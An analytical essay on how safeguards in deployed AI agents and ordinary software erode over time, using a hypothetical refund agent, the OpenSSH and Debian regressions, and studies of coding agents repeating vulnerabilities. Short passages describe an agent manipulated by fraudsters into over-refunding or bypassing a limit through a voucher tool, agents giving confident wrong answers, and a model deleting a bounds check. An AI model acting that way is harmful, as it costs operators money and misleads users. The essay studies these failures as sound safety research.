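# How safety properties of deployed AI systems decay as those systems change

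## What a safety property is and what can change around it

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with everything that shapes how it acts in use: the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, the permissions that limit those tools, its memory, and the filters and monitoring around it. Many of these systems are agents, in which the model chooses a step, acts through a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is finished or it needs a person. Companies test agents before release and add rules afterwards when something goes wrong, but the agents keep changing. The provider might replace the model with a new version, a developer might shorten the instructions, or someone might connect a new payment service. Any of these changes can undo a rule that was added after an earlier failure, and often nobody notices until that failure returns.

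An invented online shop has a support agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. Last year, fraudsters claimed that their laptops had arrived broken and persuaded the agent to refund them up to 900 dollars per claim. The shop then barred the agent from refunding more than 200 dollars without an employee's approval.

### The parts of the agent and who changes them

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. In the post, "harness" means the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule that an agent filing travel expenses should flag anything over a hundred dollars. Engineers mostly use the word more broadly, for all the software and text around a model that turn it into an agent. A finer division is more useful for studying decay, because different people maintain different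 parts.

| Part | In the refund agent | Who changes it | What tends to prompt a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A language model rented from a provider | The provider; the shop chooses among versions | A new release, a retirement, a lower price |
| Instructions | Text on how to treat customers, including the refund rule | Developers, sometimes with a coding agent | A complaint, a new product, a clean-up |
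| Tools | Functions that look up orders and pay refunds | Developers, and the vendor behind the payment service | A new feature, a vendor's update |
| Permissions | Which actions need an employee's click | Administrators | Too many approval requests |
| Memory | The conversation so far, notes on returning customers | The agent, and software that shortens long conversations | Ordinary use |
| Filters | A separate program that blocks certain messages or payments | Developers or the provider | False alarms |
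| Monitoring | Logs and alerts that staff read | Operations staff | Cost, too many alerts |

Some of these parts change fast. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the model Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. In the six weeks up to the second release, Anthropic also made three changes to the surrounding software. It lowered the default for how long the model thinks, introduced a saving measure with a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints to these three changes. The post describes worse coding work and reports no safety failure, but the case is still relevant because none of the changes altered a model's weights and the company's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

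Instructions change more slowly. The best figures are for the text files, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of a session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had edited 59 to 67 percent of these files, depending on the format, in more than one commit (a saved change), usually in short bursts. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a median of two recorded edits and one author per file across 448 files. So typically only one person knows why a line is there. The next editor may also be software. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of skill files, which tell a coding agent how to do a particular job, and found that over a third of the later commits carried the signature of an AI agent or a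 bot.

An agent's memory changes without anyone editing it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, point out that an agent with frozen weights still compresses its history, adds to its notes and revises old facts, so its reliability on day one is a poor predictor of its reliability after fifty sessions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether such changes in memory also affect safety in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, and finds that how risk grows depends heavily on how the memory is designed.

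### Property, safeguard and evidence

A safety property is a statement of what the system must not do, or must always do, under stated conditions. For the shop, it might be that the agent pays no customer more than 200 dollars per order, by any route, unless an employee has approved the payment. If the limit were per payment instead of per order, the agent could give a customer five refunds of 190 dollars on one laptop, 950 dollars in total, without approval and without violating the property. The phrase "by any route" applies the limit to every tool the agent will ever have, including tools that nobody has built yet.

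A safeguard is a particular rule, check or limit that upholds the property. The shop could state the refund limit in the model's instructions, or it could add a check to the refund tool's code that rejects larger amounts regardless of what the model requests. If the instruction is lost, the property still holds as long as the check works. Without the check, the property can fail even while the instruction is in place, because the model may not follow it.

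Evidence is anything that gives people reason to believe the property holds. Suppose the shop ran 300 simulated conversations in which an insistent customer demanded more than 200 dollars, and the agent never paid. That result is direct evidence only about the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested, which may have changed by next month.

The rationale, or the reason for the limit, underlies all three. It includes the fraud and the assumptions that every payment goes through the refund tool, that the model follows a plainly worded instruction, and that nearly all honest claims fall below 200 dollars.

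### How the limit fails

Here are five ways in which the shop could lose its protection.

- A developer tidies the instructions, takes the refund sentence for clutter and deletes it.
- The agent read the limit in a policy document at the start of a long conversation. The software later replaces the older part of that conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary leaves the limit out.
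- The shop gives the agent a second tool, which issues gift vouchers. The check in the refund tool still works, and the agent sends an angry customer 600 dollars in vouchers.
- The provider retires the model. Its successor reads the same sentence and gives way more often when a customer insists.
- The shop changes the model and never reruns the 300 conversations. The limit may still hold, but nobody knows.

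These five events show four kinds of decay. The voucher tool and the new model are the same kind, though they act in different places, because each leaves the safeguard standing but removes something it relied on. The distinction matters because each kind needs a different repair, and a written reason would help with some far more than others.

**The safeguard is removed.** Developers are under pressure to delete rules, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. It advises developers to prune structure and boundaries by asking "what can I stop doing?" Its example is an agent built on Sonnet 4.5 that rushed to finish as it neared the limit of its context window. Developers added a step that cleared the context. With Opus 4.5, the agent no longer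 rushed, so the step was unnecessary.

The refund limit has a different origin. It answers to fraudsters, who do not go away when the model improves. Yet in an instruction file the two kinds of rule can look exactly alike, one imperative sentence among many. (The same article does advise a user's confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, so it is no argument for deleting limits of this sort.)

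Deleting a rule does not always count as decay, either. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, kept a ledger of 118 failures by AI agents in one personal repository and replayed five of them, with and without the fix. A newer model completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the old failure did not occur even without its fix. This is weak evidence for deleting rules, because each condition had three runs and only one of the three cases both removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for. Still, some rules do outlive their purpose, so it is useful to check whether anything else now upholds the property a deleted rule protected.

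**The safeguard exists, but the model does not see it.** A rule in a file does nothing until its text reaches the model. Wang and colleagues measured this with rules that maintainers had added to real skill files. The new rules made agents take the required action more often when the model was given the file's text. About half of that gain remained when the agent had to decide whether to open the file, as it does in real products. Stored memory has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues tested a simple system that keeps the whole conversation history and searches it for relevant passages. It lost no facts between the eighth session and the fiftieth, yet accuracy on the stored facts fell by 37 percentage points with the two GPT models they compared, mostly because similar entries crowded out the right one. The agent seldom admitted that it did not know and instead gave a well-formed wrong answer.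 A support agent that could no longer see its limit would do roughly the same.

**The safeguard is in view but rests on a false assumption.** In one of the plainest cases, which *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines, an instruction sends a coding agent to a folder that has since been moved. Duplicate rules cause the same problem when an editor updates one copy and forgets the other. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same repository. In 16.1 percent of the pairs, an agent following one section would have behaved differently from an agent following the other. They found no flat contradictions, and some of the differences may be deliberate. A refund limit of 200 dollars in one file and 500 in another would be harder to justify. The voucher tool is a worse case still because the assumption that failed, that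 all payments take one route, was never written down, so no sentence in the shop's files has become false.

**Only the evidence has gone stale.** In this case, the safety property itself may still hold. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for when a system no longer merits a favourable judgement it once earned, after its circumstances have changed, even though the documents remain on file and the system still appears to comply. The paper names three recurring sources: drift in memory or retrieved material, new versions of tools, and changes in the environment or workload. Of the 262 papers on agent testing that it surveys, 14 were mainly about whether a result stays valid over time.

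### The claim that unrecorded reasons cause the decay

A natural explanation for why fixes erode is that the reasons for them go unrecorded. Someone adds a limit after a failure and writes down the limit but not the failure. The people who remember the failure move on. A later editor sees the rule's drawbacks but not its purpose or benefit, and removes or weakens it. If so, the remedy is to record the reason for each fix.

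Missing reasons are common. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,262 changes to the prompts in 243 software projects, up to August 2024. The commit messages mentioned the prompt change in only 21.9 percent of cases, and some of those messages were as brief as "Tweak prompts". The study does not connect missing reasons, the supposed cause, to any harm.

The best test of whether recorded reasons help preserve rules would be to ask two groups of maintainers to shorten the same overgrown instruction file, with reasons attached for only one group, and count how many limits that still mattered survived. The test should also count the obsolete rules that people kept, since a recorded reason ought to make an obsolete rule easier to remove. Short of an experiment, it would support the claim if rules with reasons lasted longer than comparable rules without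 them, or if investigations of failures that came back kept finding that an editor had deleted a line without knowing its purpose. It would count against the claim if fixes failed as often with reasons on file, or if most losses occurred where no one could read a reason, as in compaction, unless the summary preserves the explanation along with the rule.

Some evidence suggests instead that instructions accumulate. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. Repositories that gained instructions outnumbered those that lost them by 2.4 to one, and the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Shanto and colleagues likewise counted 116 security headings added and 18 deleted. Perhaps people leave a rule alone when they do not know what it is for, in which case missing reasons lead to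 clutter rather than the loss of rules. But heading counts are weak evidence about the individual lines beneath them, and Chakrabarti's analysis excludes wholesale rewrites, in which at least three-quarters of a file's instructions vanished at once. About a third of all the instructions in the data disappeared in such rewrites, although some may have returned in wording that the matching procedure missed. The refund limit would be most at risk during a rewrite of this kind.

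Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger poses another problem for the claim. A standing policy in that repository required a recorded reason for every fix to a repeatable failure, yet 39 of the 47 failures with known outcomes came back. I would not rely on this ratio, because a single repeat counted as a return while a success required seven days without a repeat, and nearly half of the 118 repairs only corrected a document and added no rule.

 

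### Rasmussen's account of drift

Safety engineers have an older explanation that relies little on forgetting. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described people searching for easier and cheaper ways to work within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push away from the first and workers push away from the second, so practice migrates towards unsafe performance. Overlapping defences hide this movement because a breach of one "has no immediate, visible effect" while the others hold. Rasmussen's main case is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments had made decisions about loading, docking and timetables that seemed reasonable from their own positions, but none of them could see the combined result.

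The refund agent could drift in the same way. If a fraud filter catches most large claims, the shop can delete the limit in March and lose no money until someone loosens the filter in September. Everyone involved might know why the limit existed and still want faster refunds and fewer approval requests, and writing down the reason does not remove that pressure. Rasmussen's preferred remedy is still partly similar to record-keeping, since it involves identifying the boundaries of safe operation explicitly and making them visible to the people who work near them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation, turned the account into equations and reproduced the drift under various scenarios. This shows that the account is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

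## How fixes in ordinary software come undone

Ordinary software is more like the refund agent than a ferry is. Its developers have also left decades of public bug reports and change histories that researchers can use to trace what happened to a fix. Studies of these records often count three different kinds of events together.

- **An incomplete fix.** The flaw never fully went away. The shop limits each payment to 200 dollars, and the fraudsters ask for five payments.
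- **A fix that creates a new flaw.** The shop builds an approval screen for large refunds, and the screen shows customers' bank details to every employee.
- **The return of the original flaw.** The limit works for a year, then someone deletes it during a clean-up and the fraud resumes.

Not knowing why earlier code was written could matter in all three cases, but in different ways. When an old flaw returns, the developer might have prevented it by knowing the reason for the original fix. When a fix creates a new flaw, it might have helped to know the reason for the neighbouring code that the fix disturbed. An incomplete fix usually means that the developer misunderstood the flaw, so a record of earlier decisions would do little to prevent it.

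### How often fixes go wrong

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) has the broadest count. It sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the share was 39 percent. These figures combine incomplete fixes with fixes that caused new problems, and they don't measure how often old flaws return.

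Yin and colleagues also found that the developers and reviewers behind wrong fixes usually knew too little about the code. Developers who had never touched the files in question made 27 percent of the wrong fixes. This gives some support to the idea that fixes come undone when knowledge is lost. But developers who had worked on the files before made the other 73 percent, and unless newcomers made a smaller share of the correct fixes, the 27 percent isn't evidence that unfamiliarity was to blame. Developers who know a file may also not know why a particular line is in it.

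Wu, who built a tool called Klaus to address the problem, later put the share of incorrect Linux kernel patches lower, at about 6 percent. Some of these patches add security flaws, and others leave the old flaw partly open. The lower figure doesn't show that developers have improved, because the earlier one covers fixes for bugs found after release and Wu's covers kernel patches. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which the fix for one regression accidentally introduces the next.

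### One array in ImageMagick

In *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate security fixes that create new security flaws. They studied ImageMagick, an image-processing program written mostly in C, starting from 400 entries in two existing collections of vulnerability fixes. They kept fixes that changed a single file and traced later changes to the same lines. Then they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge whether each later change repaired a flaw that the earlier fix had introduced, and told it to answer "No" if the earlier fix was merely incomplete. After checking the model's answers by hand, they had 81 pairs of commits.

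Dividing 81 by 400 does not give a failure rate, because the filter on single-file fixes and the choice of one C program with a long history of memory errors both shaped the sample. The paper's worked example also raises doubt about what the 81 pairs contain.

In the example, ImageMagick sets aside memory for a table called a colour map. The original code reserved one entry for each colour in the image, but the program could run past the end of the table. On 30 May 2018, a developer tried to fix this by reserving one more entry. That was still too few when the image had fewer colours than a fixed constant, MaxMap, because the program could still need MaxMap entries. If MaxMap were 255 and the image had ten colours, the original code would reserve 10 entries and the first fix 11. The second fix, on 8 April 2019, reserved whichever was larger, the number of colours or MaxMap, which in this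 case would be 255. The flaw remained for 313 days after the first fix, through 1,094 commits and six releases.

Shimmi and colleagues present this as a new vulnerability that the first fix introduced, but they also write that after the first fix "the buffer could still overflow". That describes an incomplete fix, which their prompt was meant to exclude. The developer had found the right line but misjudged the size of the problem. A note explaining the first fix would probably have contained the same misjudgement.

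The study then examined whether the state of the project helped to explain such failures. For four severe cases, picked at random from those that met its criteria, it tracked the number of open issues relative to code size and how long issues stayed open. It also counted active contributors across the project and found between four and seven in every six-month period. The number of open issues relative to code size was rising before the faulty fix in three cases and falling in the fourth. Without the same measurements around fixes that held, four cases cannot show whether a rise is a warning sign or normal variation in a busy project. None of the measures captures whether anyone had written down why the code was written that way.

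### Bug fixes that opened security holes at Mozilla

*An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) examines fixes, usually for ordinary bugs, that introduced new vulnerabilities into Mozilla's software, chiefly the Firefox browser. Since 2018, Mozilla's bug tracker has had a field that links a flaw to the change that caused it, and Mozilla's developers confirm each link. Of 6,667 public security reports, 187 had the field filled in. The researchers traced 78 of these flaws to 72 bug fixes, some of which had caused more than one flaw.

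The study left out 77 flaws that came from new features and other enhancements, and 28 from engineering tasks such as restructuring code. Bug fixes therefore account for fewer than half of the traced vulnerabilities, so a team that reviewed only its fixes would miss most of the changes that caused security regressions.

In 5 of the 72 reports, someone had raised the possible security effects of the fix. One commenter called the code in question "very fragile and a great source of security bugs", and the fix still introduced a vulnerability. The study has no comparison group of harmless fixes, so the lack of discussion in the other 67 reports doesn't show that people broke the code because they weren't thinking about security. Developers may discuss security in only 7 percent of harmless fixes too.

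The same gap affects the finding that 34 of the 72 fixes reorganised code, for example by moving a function to another module or removing duplicate code. These changes sound like the tidying that threatens the refund rule, and reorganising code may well be risky, but confirming that would require knowing what share of harmless fixes also did it.

The findings on how the flaws were detected depend less on a comparison. Mozilla's users reported 30 of them. Dynamic analysis tools, which monitor a running program for errors such as the use of memory it has already released, found 24, or about 30 percent. Crashes in ordinary use and failed internal checks revealed most of the rest. One flaw was discovered seven years after the fix that caused it. A developer relying on tools to catch mistakes would therefore have missed most of these flaws, although the sample leaves out any mistakes that the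 tools caught before anyone filed a report.

Braz and colleagues also interviewed five Mozilla developers, each with at least ten years on the project. Two said Mozilla had no guidelines for avoiding security regressions during bug fixes. Three pointed out that tests cannot cover every platform or every interaction between parts of the code. One described giving security bugs to newer colleagues to teach them the "security impacts and assumptions" in that part of the code. Newer developers can learn the reasons behind the code this way, but only while someone who knows those reasons is there to teach them.

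### The return of OpenSSH's 2006 flaw

None of these studies measures how often an original flaw returns, but one well-documented case shows how it can happen. Most administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote Linux servers. If someone connects and does not log in within two minutes, an alarm interrupts the server program, whatever it is doing. A short function called a signal handler then ends the connection.

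A signal handler must do very little, because it may have interrupted the program halfway through rearranging its memory. OpenSSH's handler wrote a line to the log, which allocates memory on most Linux systems. An attacker who timed the interruption exactly could corrupt the memory and take full control of the machine. Mark Dowd reported the flaw in 2006. The developers then put the logging code behind a condition, so that it ran only on systems with a safe way to log from a handler. On other systems, the program exited without logging.

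That fix held for 14 years. In October 2020, a change titled "revised log infrastructure for OpenSSH" dropped the condition and brought the flaw back. *regreSSHion* (2024), the advisory from Qualys, the security company that discovered the flaw's return, calls the removal accidental. The company's researchers broke into a 32-bit test system in six to eight hours on average. Qualys' companion post, *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), reports over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers reachable from the internet and calls for thorough regression testing, which checks whether old faults have come back.

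The developers had left a partial explanation in the code. In FreeBSD's copy of the 2006 patch, the condition is named DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND, from which an experienced reader can infer that it concerns safe logging in signal handlers. No comment beside it describes the attack it prevents.

The public explanation was wrong. According to the 2006 entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, attackers might run their own code if an optional login method called GSSAPI was switched on. In September 2006, Josh Bressers objected in Red Hat's bug tracker that the GSSAPI code was harmless and the official details were misleading. The security researcher Solar Designer (2024) pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that the error was still in the entry in July 2024 and had confused discussion of the new flaw at least twice. A developer who trusted the entry could have concluded that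 the safeguard was pointless on any server without GSSAPI, though there is no sign that whoever removed it had read the entry.

OpenSSH's maintainers came close to finding the regression within months. In March 2021, Harnett (2021) opened a bug report, *sshd dumps core after authentication timeout*, describing occasional crashes in the first release with the flaw. Miller (2021), one of the maintainers, wrote a patch that should avoid the crash but added, "I still don't understand why this condition did not exist previously." Tucker (2021) approved the patch 43 minutes later, with a guess about how alarms behave when a program starts a copy of itself. Three years later, Solar Designer noticed that the crash had the same cause as the vulnerability, and Qualys confirmed it.

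Miller, under the username djm (2021), explained the patch in the commit message *don't sigdie() in signal handler in privsep child process*, writing that the old call could violate the restrictions on a low-privilege part of the server. That was true, but it described only the symptom. Miller then closed the report as fixed. In February 2022, Tucker simplified the same handler, partly to remove a different timing risk, and left the dangerous logging call in place.

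The patch also helped create a new flaw. It made the handler call a general cleanup function that, as Solar Designer explains, was never meant to run inside a signal handler. In OpenSSH's own code this was safe in practice. But Red Hat, which distributes a modified OpenSSH with its version of Linux, had added auditing code to the cleanup function, and that code released memory. Neither change was dangerous alone, but together they made Red Hat's package vulnerable. This flaw was less severe because it affected a process with fewer privileges.

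Qualys also describes a 2008 entry in the same catalogue as an incorrect fix for the original 2006 flaw. A study that classed all of these cases as "vulnerabilities that came back" would combine three different failures.

The release that repaired the logging flaw also fixed a different kind of mistake. According to OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), a recent feature was supposed to hide the rhythm of a user's typing by sending fake keystrokes among the real ones. An error made the feature useless and also broke a much older protection that concealed when someone was typing a password. The older protection failed even though Solar Designer, who designed it with Dug Song, had explained the reason for it in a public article when they designed it.

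### Debian's predictable keys

On 13 May 2008, the Linux distribution Debian told its users to replace their encryption keys. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, reported that an "incorrect Debian-specific change" to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had made its random numbers predictable, so an attacker could guess keys that depended on them. Debian had first uploaded the faulty version on 17 September 2006, almost twenty months earlier.

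Restoring the code did not repair the keys that people had already generated, and they had copied some of those keys to machines that did not run Debian. DSA, a method for digital signatures, needs a fresh secret number for every signature, so the advisory told users to treat even soundly generated DSA keys as compromised if they had ever signed something on an affected system.

In the usual account of the Debian case, a maintainer removed code without understanding what it was for. The advisory does not settle whether this is true, because it does not mention a removal, a motive, or any comment beside the code. If the usual account is right, Debian is a better example than OpenSSH of what can happen when the reason for code is not recorded, because the maintainer deleted the code on purpose and would have had a chance to read an explanation first.

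Debian and Red Hat had modified software that other people wrote and maintained. The shop is in a similar position when it builds a refund agent on a rented model. In such arrangements, either side may not know the other's reasons. In the notes for release 9.8, OpenSSH's developers warn that the attack may be easier on some Linux distributions that have switched off a protection that changes the layout of memory for each connection. They add, "yes - this is a thing, no - we don't understand why".

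### What a written reason could have prevented

The Mozilla and ImageMagick studies did not record whether the person who made a harmful change could have read the reason for the code they changed. Braz and colleagues come closest to checking this, but they searched the discussion of the new fix, not the documentation of the old code. The claim that missing reasons caused these failures is therefore an inference, and it is more plausible in some cases than in others.

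In the OpenSSH case, a document stored outside the code would probably not have prevented the removal, since nobody looks up the reason for a line they do not realise they are deleting. A blunt comment beside the condition might have alerted the developer or a reviewer. A test that failed whenever the handler logged unsafely would have helped even if nobody had noticed the change.

A written reason would have been most useful during the crash investigation in 2021, when Miller asked why the problem had not existed before. The answer was that a safeguard from 2006 was gone. A comment beside the safeguard might well have been deleted with it, so the reason would have had to be kept somewhere an investigator would search, such as a decision record that named the signal handler. It would also have had to be correct, unlike the catalogue entry.

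Security teams sometimes have good grounds for leaving out the reason for a fix. Mozilla keeps reports of security flaws private until users have had time to update, usually for about six months, and asks contributors not to add public links that would hint at the problem. Tests can also reveal a flaw. One developer whom Braz and colleagues interviewed said the team cannot simply add a test for a vulnerability because "that will paint a target on the change". The shop has the same problem with its refund rule. If the agent's instructions explain how the laptop fraud worked, any customer who persuades the agent to reveal them learns how to attempt it.

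## How coding agents repeat vulnerabilities they have fixed

OpenSSH lost its safeguard fourteen years after its developers added it. A coding agent can lose the lesson of a fix by its next session, because using a model does not change its weights. While the agent works, what it has learned about the task exists only in its context, the text the model reads before each step. A new session starts with a new context, which contains the new request, the instruction files and any stored memory. If the lesson is not in any of those, the agent no longer has it. The repaired code is still in the repository, but the agent sees it only if it opens the file that contains it.

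Suppose the online shop has a coding agent build its complaints page. The agent stores half-written complaints in the server's memory without limiting their number, so anyone can crash the server by sending a million of them. A security test fails, and the agent adds a limit. A week later, in a new session, it writes a page for uploading photos of broken laptops and again sets no limit. This is a recurrence, which means the same type of flaw returns after an earlier instance was fixed. The first fix still works, unlike in OpenSSH, where a later change removed the original protection.

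### Fourteen sequences of tasks

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir et al., 2026) measured how often coding agents repeat vulnerabilities they have fixed. The researchers ran three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code) on one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the results don't describe the OpenAI and Anthropic models that the first two usually use. The tasks were short Python problems, each with one set of tests for whether the code works and another for a particular type of vulnerability. Most problems came in several variants, which the researchers grouped into families.

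Each of the 14 sequences began with a task on which the agent had written working but insecure code. The researchers showed the agent the failing security tests, without naming the flaw, and asked for a fix. If the fix passed both sets of tests, the agent was given zero, three or six unrelated tasks, followed by two tasks prone to the same type of vulnerability. One was from the same family as the repaired task and the other was from a different family. The researchers ran each of the last two tasks five times under every condition.

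The agents fixed 85.7 percent of the flaws. In a new session, they then wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7 percent of runs. Agents that had never met the earlier failure did so in 27.5 percent. Guo and colleagues define the retention gain as the baseline rate minus the recurrence rate:

retention gain = 27.5 − 26.7 = 0.8 percentage points

The gain would be zero if the fix had no effect on later work, and 27.5 if the flaw never came back. The measured gain of 0.8 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 14 sequences, the study could have missed a real gain of a few points, but not a large one.

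The agents could write the secure version. When the later task came in the same conversation as the fix, the recurrence rate on variants of the repaired task fell from 36.7 percent to 13.9 percent, and it was still only 15.4 percent after six unrelated tasks.

### Why the agents' notes did not carry over

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent wrote the vulnerability again. Ranges cover the three distances from the fix.

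| What the agent had at the later task | Same family (%) | Different family (%) | Both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier fix | 36.7 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| A fix in an earlier session | 30.6–35.8 | 17.8–21.7 | 26.7 |
| The fix still in the conversation | 13.9–17.1 | 20.0–25.1 | 19.2 |
| Its own note about the fix | 13.9–15.6 | 13.9–16.7 | 15.0 |
| All 218 published principles | | | 24.2 |
| Only the relevant published principles | | | 23.3 |
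| The relevant principle, restated for the class of code | | | 16.7 |

All three agents had their memory features switched on, but none recorded a fix unprompted. When the researchers asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. On variants of the repaired task, the notes worked as well as keeping the whole conversation, but on other families the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

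This is partly because nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to the functions or data fields of the task just finished. The shop's agent might write "limit saved_complaints to 10,000 entries", which is useful to anyone rewriting the complaints page but gives an agent building a photo upload no reason to think of limits.

The published principles, from the software security foundation OWASP, have the opposite fault of being too general. Those relevant to unlimited storage include "Validate data range" and "Validate data length". An experienced programmer can work out from these that a shared store needs a maximum number of entries, but the agents mostly did not. Recurrence fell clearly once the researchers restated the principle for a class of code, telling the agent that whenever code adds a caller's data to a shared, long-lived store, it must limit both the number of entries and the size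 of each.

The 16.7 percent figure somewhat overstates how well the remedy works, because the researchers picked the right principle for each task by hand. Still, the comparison qualifies the claim that fixes erode because nobody records the reasons for them. The agents recorded nothing, and recording something helped, but an OWASP principle directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks, so most of the knowledge was already written down. A written reason seems to help an agent very little unless it describes the situation where it applies.

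### How PRECEPT revises its principles

PRECEPT, the system that Guo and colleagues built, automates this restating. It starts from a library of published principles, copied word for word. Each principle can then gain a description of the situation where it applies, the check that must hold there, and the behaviour that must remain allowed. Another field records the principle's source and the step that last changed it. The library goes through many rounds of revision:

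1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks with the current library.
2. Separate instances of the same model look for the cause of each failure. The library may lack a suitable principle, or the agent may not have opened the right document. The agent may also have read the principle and still written insecure code, or applied it so strictly that the code rejects valid input.
3. These instances draft a revision that addresses the cause. If the draft reuses names or details from a training task, it goes back for rewriting.
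4. The agent runs tasks afresh with the old and the new library, and PRECEPT keeps the revision only if the results meet a statistical rule.

The check in step three flagged 147 of the 338 revisions drafted in the main runs, most often because they included names specific to a task. The check was needed because the model kept making the mistake that had spoiled the agents' notes.

One principle concerned redirects, in which a website sends a visitor to another address. The agent read the published version and still wrote code that redirected to any address. A later version led the agent to add a check, but the check allowed addresses beginning with two slashes, which browsers treat as pointing to a different site. PRECEPT traced the failure to the wording of the check and revised that wording.

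Step four needs fresh runs because an agent's results vary by chance. A revision targets tasks that have just failed, and some of those would have passed on a second try without the revision. Guo and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with an earlier version of their rule. That version had a 68 percent chance of accepting a revision that did nothing when it used the old runs, compared with 12 percent when it used fresh runs. The current rule also compares every new library with the agent without a library. The share of working code may not fall clearly more than three points below that fixed starting point, which stops many small losses from adding up.

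With the finished library, recurrence in new sessions fell to 11.5 percent, a retention gain of 16 points. The agents received the library only at the later task, and PRECEPT had built it from other task families, so most of the drop probably comes from better general guidance rather than from remembering the particular fix. Guo and colleagues also gave agents the library from the beginning. In 20 of the 42 pairings of agent and sequence, the agent wrote secure, working code in all five attempts at the first task, so there was nothing to fix. In 17 others, the agent still introduced the flaw and repaired it, and recurrence was 24.5 percent, against 32.0 percent without the library. The library had already failed once in these cases, so a smaller benefit is unsurprising.

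The library also caused some failures. One principle, learned from leaks of sensitive information, was to fill in templates with a particular Python function. That function garbled the templates in the command injection tasks, where Codex's share of working code fell from 69 to 46 percent. A limit on the average loss across all tasks can be met even when the loss on one type of task is large.

### What the recurrence figures cover

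The researchers chose starting tasks that all three agents had failed, favouring those the agents failed most often, so the 26.7 percent does not estimate how often coding agents repeat their mistakes in general. The comparison with 27.5 percent is sounder, since both figures come from the same later tasks. The measure counts only code that works but fails its security tests, so an agent that wrote broken code would be recorded as not repeating the flaw. Every later task required new code, so the study does not cover cases like OpenSSH, where a fix was undone.

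PRECEPT's success did not extend to real projects. On 48 test tasks drawn from existing Python repositories, only 10.5 to 13.5 percent of Codex's working code was secure, with any of the libraries or with none. Guo and colleagues examined 30 tasks on which the agent had a library but wrote working, insecure code. About half of these tasks required knowing how the specific project enforces security, such as the permission rules of a particular content-management system. On 10 of the 30, Codex never opened a library document. The researchers plan to build principles from each project's earlier security fixes, which might supply the missing knowledge.

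### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

In the 14 sequences, the agent could not see the repaired code in its next session. In a real repository it could, along with any similar code that nobody had repaired. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this surrounding code matters. The researchers took 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, removed the code and asked agents to rewrite it. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The researchers then ran the program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

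Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 percent to 42 percent. The models include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not limited to older or smaller ones. However, the researchers chose places that had close counterparts elsewhere in the project, and the effect was much weaker when the task did not require the existing code. When agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones, the share of secure solutions was on average 7.8 points lower if the neighbouring applications were insecure.

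As in the 14 sequences, the agents often did not use knowledge they had. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed but did not close the gap in the C and C++ projects. In the web applications, agents given this warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style, which suggests that they relied less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

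Fixing only one of the shop's four unlimited stores leaves three bad examples for the next session. Fixing all four would help even an agent that never reads a note, and would leave fewer flaws to exploit in the meantime.

### Repeated editing of the same code

Other studies come closer to showing how a fix is undone, because they have a model revise the same code several times. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten secure code samples and asked it to improve each one ten times, with no human review between rounds. They report 37.6 percent more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The samples began with no known flaws, so this increase is presumably relative to the first round. In one example, the researchers asked for faster code, mentioning only speed and memory use, and the model's first revision removed a safeguard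 that checked memory bounds.

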